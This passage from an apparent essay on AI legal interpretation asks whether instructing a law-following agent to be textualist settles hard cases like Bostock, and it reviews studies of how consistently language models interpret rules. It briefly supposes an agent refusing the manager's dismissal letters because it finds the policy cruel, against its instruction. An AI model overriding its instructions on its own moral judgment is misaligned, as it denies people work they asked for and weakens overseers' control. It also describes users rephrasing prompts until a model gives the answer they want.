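Neither the words of Title VII nor the developer's instruction has changed since May. An agent told only to find the statute's public meaning in 1964, and persuaded by Kavanaugh's dissent, could keep telling the manager that the policy is lawful. So the developer needs a second instruction, to follow the Supreme Court even when the agent thinks the Court misread the statute. Human lawyers take this rule for granted, and it works well. Six years after *Bostock*, *Employment Implications of the Supreme Court's Decision Impacting Transgender Athletes* (Scheck and Raines, 2026) still advised employers to treat the case as controlling under Title VII. But that stability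 comes from the rule of following the Supreme Court, which purposivists accept too.

If the manager asks in July about separate dress codes for men and women, the agent is in the same position as in May, before the ruling, because Gorsuch expressly left dress codes for later cases.

### Nearly the same words in another statute

Suppose the company also runs a school that receives federal money, and the manager asks whether the school may keep a transgender girl off the girls' running team. Title IX forbids discrimination "on the basis of sex", which looks like a paraphrase of Title VII. The agent must decide whether *Bostock* applies to Title IX too, and there were respectable arguments both ways. In January 2026 KVIA reported that Idaho and West Virginia, with the Trump administration's support, wanted to limit *Bostock* to employment, but that Title VII rulings had often extended to other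 areas of discrimination law.

An agent in West Virginia that followed the latest ruling in the *B. P. J.* litigation would have changed its answer three times while the statute stayed the same. According to the Supreme Court opinions, the trial court first made a preliminary finding that the state's ban on transgender girls in girls' sports violated Title IX as applied to B. P. J., but it later ruled for the state. The appeals court reversed and ordered judgment for B. P. J. In June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, with no justice dissenting on that point.

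The justices' agreement on that result also does not settle how the agent should answer the next question. If the manager asks whether the school may expel a student for being transgender, an agent that followed Sotomayor's opinion would say no. The answer under Gorsuch's opinion is uncertain because he requires Congress to give schools clear notice, and Kavanaugh's opinion does not address the question.

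Even Gorsuch's record was an uncertain guide to how he would rule. The day before the argument in *B. P. J.*, *Gorsuch's Bostock ruling looms over trans athlete cases* (Mark, 2026) reported doubts about his vote, although his 2020 opinion was well known.

### If one of the opinions was simply right

Someone who thinks Gorsuch read Title VII correctly will say that a competent textualist agent would have refused to write the letters in May. Michael Dorf takes roughly this view of the opinions in *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (Dorf on Law, 2026), which praises Gorsuch for following a first principle of textualism, that we are governed by a law's provisions rather than by its legislators' main concerns. On this account, the dissenters departed from textualism, so their disagreement with Gorsuch doesn't show a gap in the method.

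That may be right about expected applications, but it does not help choose the comparator. The agent in the second row of the table ignores what legislators expected and still permits the policy. Kavanaugh also claimed to reject legislators' subjective intentions.

Dorf adds that Kavanaugh's majority opinion in *B. P. J.* relied on the intentions and expectations of the Congress that passed Title IX, and wonders why Gorsuch and Roberts joined all of it. He seems to overstate the reliance on intent, since Kavanaugh wrote about the "ordinary meaning" of "sex" in the early 1970s, which is what textualists normally look for. Still, if an experienced constitutional scholar and the justice who wrote the opinion would describe the same passage so differently, a developer can hardly expect an agent to know from the word "textualist" which of them to imitate.

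A more capable agent might find an argument that settles which comparator to use, and Eidelson's account of "because of such individual's X" is a good candidate. But that argument, rather than the instruction to be textualist, would then determine the answer, and the developer would have to judge whether it was sound or only clever. A developer who already thinks Gorsuch was right and wants the agent to agree should write the steps of Gorsuch's argument into the instruction.

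### A more detailed instruction

A developer could replace the instruction to be textualist with specific rules that require the agent to read whole phrases, give legal terms their legal sense, and consult social context only when two readings remain. This would be an improvement, because users and regulators could see what the developer had chosen.

An instruction specific enough to settle *Bostock* would more or less have to contain the answer. "When you change an employee's sex, hold constant the sex to which the employee is attracted" gives Gorsuch's answer, but no textualist would consider it part of a general method. More general rules don't settle the case. Berman and Krishnamurthi's principle is to hold constant whatever motivated the employer, but the agent must still decide how to describe that motive. The instruction would have to specify a dozen kinds of choice, and because justices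 make these choices differently for treaties, tariffs and employment law, it would also need rules about when to switch. The agent would then have to interpret the instruction itself.

The developer's authority is also a problem. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend law as a constraint partly because AI developers are a narrow group and should not impose their own values. But in May 2020, a developer who told every agent to hold orientation constant would have decided for all its customers a question that Congress had not clearly answered and the Supreme Court had not yet decided. The developer might not have noticed, since the instruction looks technical. Kolt and colleagues would require companies to disclose their legal design decisions, specifications and system prompts. Disclosure would let other people object, but it would not give the developer the authority of a court.

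### Easy cases

*Bostock* is famous because it was a hard case, and most legal questions are easier. The Supreme Court grants fewer than 1 percent of the petitions it receives (City Journal, 2026) and heard 59 cases in the 2025–26 term (Bomboy, *The Supreme Court in Review*, 2026). Good lawyers disagree on most of the questions in those cases, so the cases are little evidence of how often an agent would face such a question.

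The justices agree surprisingly often even about these. Truscott and Feldman, in *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, count 42 percent of that term's decisions as unanimous, while The Washington Times (2025) reported that the share had been half two years earlier. For the 2025–26 term, KEYT reported 43 percent of the first 50 decisions, with eight cases still to come. KION's version of the story, *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026), reported more than half of 46, which is inconsistent with KEYT's count, so the figure for that term is rough. Gorsuch has cited the rate with some pride, because lower courts had disagreed about the cases.

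This objection limits the argument considerably. An agent that had to tell a manager whether Title VII allows separate pay scales for men and women would get it right under any of the choices in the table. But a purposivist agent would get it right too, so these cases don't show that the instruction to be a textualist accomplishes much. The unanimity figures also cover constitutional and procedural cases as well as statutes, and they count votes, not reasons, on which justices who agree about a result can still differ, as they did in *B. P. J.*

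Hard questions may also be more common for an agent than for the average reader of statutes. Managers rarely ask about policies that are obviously lawful, and they have most reason to ask when a policy's legality is unclear. Even if only one question in a thousand were like *Bostock*, an agent that handled a million questions a year would face a thousand of them.

### Predicting the court instead

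O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that the agent might avoid the problem by predicting how the relevant court would decide. It would have to predict honestly, without counting on its ability to bribe a judge or hide evidence. This approach is attractive because the agent defers to people with authority to decide.

In May 2020 the agent would first have needed to choose which court's law to follow. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, allowed employers to dismiss people for being gay, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, did not. The agent's location could therefore matter, and Kolt and colleagues list the location of its servers, its developer and its user among the possible ways to determine it. But a lawsuit over a dismissal in May would have been decided after the Supreme Court ruled, and that ruling applied to firings from years before, so a prudent agent would have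 tried to predict how the Supreme Court would rule.

To predict the Court's decision in Bostock well, an agent would have studied all nine justices, including several who are not committed textualists. It would have estimated how Roberts was likely to vote, not which reading of the statute was best. The instruction to be a textualist would then be useful only as information about some of the justices. Prediction may well be the better policy, but a developer who adopts it has abandoned the idea that an interpretive method settles the agent's answer.

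Prediction also fails where no court will rule. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a judge. A developer's own rules are also unlikely to. Kolt and colleagues imagine an agent whose system prompt says "respect privacy" and whose user wants to unmask anonymous social media accounts. They suggest using legal methods of interpretation to work out what the phrase requires. If textualist agents disagreed about that phrase as the justices disagreed about "because of", only the developer could settle the dispute.

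### The value of consistency

Perhaps using the same reading every time matters more than which reading the agent adopts. Human judges disagree, but if a single model treated every employer alike, people would at least know what to expect. Scalia wanted textualism to provide predictability, and on this view a machine could provide it where the justices did not.

Experiments would need to test whether models are that consistent. If one is, the consistency comes from the model, not from the instruction. Two companies could give their models the same instruction and consistently get opposite answers. An employer could then choose the agent whose answer permitted its policy.

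A widely used model would also repeat its mistakes everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if one trial judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent behaved, the system would amplify that judge's legal philosophy. They propose that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes first. The same worry applies to a developer's choice of comparator, which no panel reviews. Some inconsistency is also useful. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Bostock* only after some lower courts had broken with a long-settled reading.

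### Whether purposivism would do better

The argument is no reason to make the agent a purposivist, because a purposivist must choose between descriptions of the law's purpose, much as a textualist must choose between descriptions of Bostock himself. If the purpose of Title VII's ban on sex discrimination was to open jobs to women, the Georgia company's policy hardly interferes with it. If the purpose was to make sex irrelevant to hiring and firing, the policy does interfere, since the company punishes men for an attraction to men that it approves of in women. The finding counts more against textualism only because textualism's supporters have promised that it leaves judges less to choose.

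### What the instruction still rules out

The instruction does settle a good deal, including several variations on the manager's question. If the company dismissed gay men but kept lesbians, the policy would be unlawful under every row of the table. If the company refused to protect a man from sexual harassment because the Congress of 1964 was thinking of women, all three justices who wrote opinions would reject that defense. They would also reject the excuse that a woman's sex was only one of two reasons for her dismissal, or that the company had promoted many other women.

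Telling an agent to be textualist also limits what it can forbid. No textualist could find protection in Title VII for an employee about to be fired for supporting the wrong football team, even if the employee deserves sympathy. A textualist agent also could not block the Georgia policy on Posner's ground that judges should update old statutes.

These limits apply to the agent's reasons as well as its results, which helps anyone reviewing its work. If the agent refuses to write the letters in July 2020 because the policy is cruel, it has reached the legally correct result without following its instruction, and a reviewer can see this from its explanation. A reviewer would find it much harder to catch an agent that also objected to the policy as cruel but then chose its comparator to support that objection.

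## Language models asked to interpret legal text

Few researchers have tested how far an instruction about method changes a language model's answers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They gave models written rules, told them how to interpret the rules, and measured how much the models disagreed. The rules were instructions for a chatbot, not statutes, but the developer of a law-following agent faces the same problem.

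### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

He and his colleagues imagine a group of reasonable interpreters who apply the same rule to the same conduct. They call an interpretive strategy reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support, and reaches its judgment through coherent reasoning. Textualism and purposivism both meet these conditions.

Each interpreter says whether the conduct complies with the rule. If p is the share who say yes, the disagreement is the Shannon entropy of the answers, a quantity from information theory measured in bits:

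H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the group splits evenly. A high value suggests that the rule, or the range of acceptable strategies, is underspecified.

One of the three opinions in *Bostock* found the employers liable, so p is one third and H = (1/3 × 1.585) + (2/3 × 0.585) = 0.918 bits. He and colleagues counted anything from 0.9 upward as high entropy, so the case qualifies. Counting votes instead of opinions makes p two thirds, because six of the nine justices sided with the employees, but the entropy is still 0.918. The formula gives the same result whichever side has the majority, so entropy cannot be used to determine which side was right.

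The figure also depends on who counts as a reasonable interpreter. If Alito was right that the majority opinion was not textualist, only the two dissents would remain, the entropy would be 0, and Title VII would look perfectly clear. If we exclude Kavanaugh's opinion instead, one opinion remains on each side and the entropy rises to 1. The second case contradicts the paper's claim that narrowing the set of permitted strategies can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged. Narrowing the set may well lower the entropy on average, but it can also raise it by removing interpreters from the larger side.

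### Telling models to read narrowly

For their main experiment, He and colleagues used five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all from 2024 or 2025. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and asked each model whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with them. Without any instruction about method, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. They disagreed most often, in 94 percent of conversations, about a rule that a response must acknowledge everyone's right to equality, fair treatment and freedom from discrimination.

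The researchers then took the five most divisive rules and had the models judge 5,000 conversations under each of 12 strategies. The Narrow strategy, which represents textualism, is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words, using common dictionary definitions, without guessing at the rule's goals. The Broad strategy, which represents purposivism, allows the model to depart from the literal text when that serves the rule's purpose. The other ten come from canons in Scalia and Garner's treatise. The table gives the average entropy across the five models.

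| Rule for the chatbot's response | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality and protection against discrimination | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
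| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Averaged over the five rules, entropy, which measures disagreement among the models, fell from 0.67 to 0.58 under the textualist instruction and to 0.59 under the purposivist one. The two instructions therefore reduced disagreement by nearly the same amount, roughly an eighth. For the anti-discrimination rule, the textualist instruction lowered entropy only from 0.81 to 0.79, which is within the margin of error. Entropy is 0.72 when five models split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two, so an average of 0.79 means that models given the same textualist instruction still usually disagreed about that rule.

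Most of that disagreement seems to come from the models rather than the strategies. When a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied different strategies to the anti-discrimination rule, it almost never changed its answer. Even the most divisive combination of strategies produced an entropy of 0.029, the lowest for any of the 56 rules. A likely explanation is that most of the conversations had nothing to do with discrimination. A response about computer code recognizes no right to equality, so one reader will say that it breaks the rule and another that the rule doesn't apply. The models may have differed on this point, with each giving the same answer under every strategy.

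For other rules the method mattered more, and the Narrow and Broad instructions often reversed the judgment a model had given without instruction. When the two instructions led to opposite answers, all five models' uninstructed judgments matched the Broad answer more often than the Narrow one. If a developer had left the method unspecified, these models' interpretations would therefore have leaned towards purposivism rather than being neutral.

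The Narrow instruction is also only one version of textualism. The principle it adapts from Scalia and Garner concerns what words convey "in context", but under the instruction, the model must ignore background assumptions unless the rule states them. That resembles Grove's formalistic textualism and would exclude Alito's approach. The instruction also doesn't help a model choose a comparator.

The strategy that reduced disagreement most for the anti-discrimination rule was to treat any list as complete and any omission as deliberate. Applied to Title VII, that strategy favors the employers, who argued that Congress would have named sexual orientation if it had meant to cover it. Models that all followed it might agree about *Bostock*, but only because they had been given an instruction that favored the employers. He and colleagues claim that such instructions reduce disagreement on average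 and that the best one varies from rule to rule, and their results support both claims. They do not claim that naming a strategy such as textualism will make interpreters agree.

### Rewriting the rule

A developer can also change the rule rather than the interpreters. He et al. had one model apply all 12 strategies, as if it were 12 interpreters, while a smaller model redrafted five rules to make the answers converge. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when the rule was changed to say that responses must "not promote or condone" them. For the other four rules, entropy started between 0.32 and 0.41 and fell below 0.10.

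These reductions are much larger than those achieved by the instructions about method, although the two experiments used different rules and panels. A majority of the seven people who reviewed the new torture rule thought it mostly kept the original meaning. It's hard to agree entirely, because a soup recipe satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one, which required opposition. Another redrafting method, which relied on prompting alone, went badly wrong, turning a duty to minimize long-term risks to humanity into a duty to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

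Congress could have ended the disagreement in *Bostock* by adding sexual orientation to Title VII or by expressly excluding it. Either amendment would have brought the entropy close to 0. He et al. acknowledge that their procedure improves consistency but does not guarantee that the new rule matches what the rule-maker intended. A developer can check its own rules against what it intended, but it cannot amend Title VII.

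### Judge Newsom's proposal

Some judges have used language models for a different purpose, as evidence of how ordinary people use words. The best known is Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the court that had rejected Bostock's suit. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) was an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and described doing so in a separate opinion. He wrote that he had first thought the idea "positively ludicrous" but had become "a pretty firm 'maybe'" (quoted in Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*).

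Newsom argued that models can predict how people ordinarily use a word because they train on a wide range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether "physically restrained" covers someone held at gunpoint. Newsom asked models about the phrase, but described them more modestly, as a possible supplement to dictionaries. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters also hope that models will limit judges' discretion by leaving them less freedom to pick a convenient dictionary.

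Linguists and computer scientists have replied that training on a great deal of language does not enable a model to report on it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, think that a model asked about a word probably imitates what people have written about language, in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums, rather than surveying how people use it. This would be a particular problem for *Bostock*. Much of what people have written about "because of sex" is argument about that case, so a model asked what the phrase meant in 1964 might repeat Gorsuch or Kavanaugh.

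Another objection, made in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, is that Newsom's question presupposes a single correct answer and a model able to supply it. A chatbot's fluent paragraph may hide disagreement that a survey split 60 to 40 would show. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, add that a persuasive answer does not prove principled reasoning, because models can produce convincing legal prose without doing the work that makes a judge's opinion legitimate. They conclude that models are not currently fit for legal interpretation. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject the hope that consulting models will make judging more objective.

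Newsom asked language models only what a word or short phrase means, so even a perfectly reliable answer to such a question would not have settled which comparator to use in *Bostock*.

### One question in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models give stable answers about ordinary meaning. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance coverage scenarios that earlier researchers had put to more than 1,300 people, wording the question nine ways for each scenario. In one version, they asked whether the person in the scenario was covered, "yes or no", and in another they reversed the options. In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or that the person was not covered.

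Each of the 15 models judged 138 scenarios under nine wordings of the question. The model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. One wording, which asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, is hard even for people to follow. But even without the four wordings that most often produced an answer unlike the others, the model's verdict stayed the same only a third of the time. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the plainest version of the question, so they were evidently not responding to the facts.

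GPT-4 did best, giving the same verdict under at least eight wordings for 68 of the 138 scenarios. It also came closest to the human answers, but its judgments explained only 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought each policyholder was covered (R² = 0.60). With a cutoff chosen in hindsight, it matched the human majority 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people thought the artist was covered.

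Whether 83 percent is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six disqualifying. They also report a study by Eric Martínez, in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of a set of disputes that American courts had already decided. Martínez concluded more favorably that models can track public consensus at least as well as courts do. Comparing models with courts is fair if the judge would otherwise rely on intuition, but the result is less reassuring for an agent that acts on its answer without a judge.

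The instability also lets users rephrase a question until the model gives the answer they want, which critics call prompt shopping. The personnel manager in Georgia could do this with the dismissal policy, perhaps without meaning to.

Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. According to Purushothama and colleagues, answers varied considerably with the wording, whichever models and training methods Choi used. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict flips. A model whose estimate moves between 70 and 95 percent, for example, reaches the same verdict each time. Purushothama and colleagues did count verdicts, and found at least one flip in nearly every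 combination of model and scenario.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that are now old. Purushothama and colleagues chose models that, except for GPT-4, had little training beyond the initial stage, because Newsom's argument relies on the volume of text that models are trained on at that stage. Their results are good evidence against that argument but weak evidence about the agents that companies deploy in late 2026.

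In a follow-up study, which *Prompting from the bench* summarizes, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 on similar insurance questions. With reasoning mode on, its answers were fairly stable when the wording changed, but they still did not match human judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) likewise reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but can still give implausible yes-or-no answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the earlier instability arose because scoring methods missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Purushothama and colleagues had partly guarded against this by comparing their scores with answers they read themselves.

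A model that gives the same answer however a question is worded prevents prompt shopping, but its consistency may hide a legal dispute. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that researchers can measure a model's uncertainty, which would tell lawyers when to be skeptical. An agent could likewise ask itself about the dismissal policy in 20 wordings and warn the manager if the answers differed. But Qwen2.5-32B's answers about the anti-discrimination rule hardly varied, even though the panel of five models disagreed about that rule in almost every conversation. An agent that checked only its own consistency would have missed that disagreement.

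Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people for reasonable quantities in 25 legal settings, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering an apartment. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. If models behave this way with Title VII, they could all give the same answer to a question that divides the public almost evenly, so their agreement would not show that the statute was clear.

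### Models in the role of judge

In other experiments, models decide cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the human judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary of the work, concludes that AI should support judges rather than try to replicate them.

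GPT-4o was formalist in that it followed legal rules and ignored sympathy. Justices Gorsuch, Alito and Kavanaugh all claimed to do the same in their *Bostock* opinions, so the finding does not indicate which opinion GPT-4o would have joined. The researchers also did not assign it a theory of statutory interpretation. Following precedent would have helped little with the dismissal policy in May 2020, before the Court decided *Bostock*.

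Simulations that assign a judicial outlook use rather coarse labels. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model judge a formalist or a substantive orientation, among others, and found that this changed both the style of the ruling and how the judge organized its substance. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which simulates the justices' questions at oral argument, describes Alito as a "textualist and originalist", Kavanaugh as a "textualist and institutionalist", and Gorsuch as an originalist. These descriptions are accurate enough, but they don't provide enough information to identify who wrote the majority opinion in *Bostock*.

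A model without an assigned method still has tendencies that could affect its choice of comparator. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would vote in 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026 and placed all of them to the left of Roberts and former justice Anthony Kennedy. But Patel and colleagues found that models' answers favored corporations and the government more than people's answers did. The first tendency would presumably help Bostock and the second Clayton County, so neither study supports a confident prediction.

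### Testing the split in *Bostock*

None of these experiments tests whether models given the same textualist instruction divide as the justices did. He et al. assigned interpretive methods but applied them to a chatbot's rules, and Purushothama et al. studied disputed legal language without assigning a method. Asking current models about Title VII would not answer this question, because their training data includes the decision and its outcome.

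An invented law would work better because it can pose the same choice of comparator as *Bostock* without the familiar parties or the known result. Suppose a town forbids clubs to exclude "any individual because of such individual's home district", and a club excludes anyone married to a person from the same district. A northerner with a northern spouse sues. The club would admit a southerner with a northern spouse but not a southerner with a southern spouse, so the outcome depends on which of them is compared with the plaintiff.

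Researchers could give this invented case to several current models in several wordings, with a textualist instruction, a purposivist instruction or no instruction, and record which comparator each model used. The condition without an instruction is essential because models that agree under the textualist instruction might also agree without it. The case would isolate the comparator but leave out the dispute over social context, because the town has no history. To test that dispute too, researchers would have to give the town a history, including what its residents thought about marriages within a district when the law passed.
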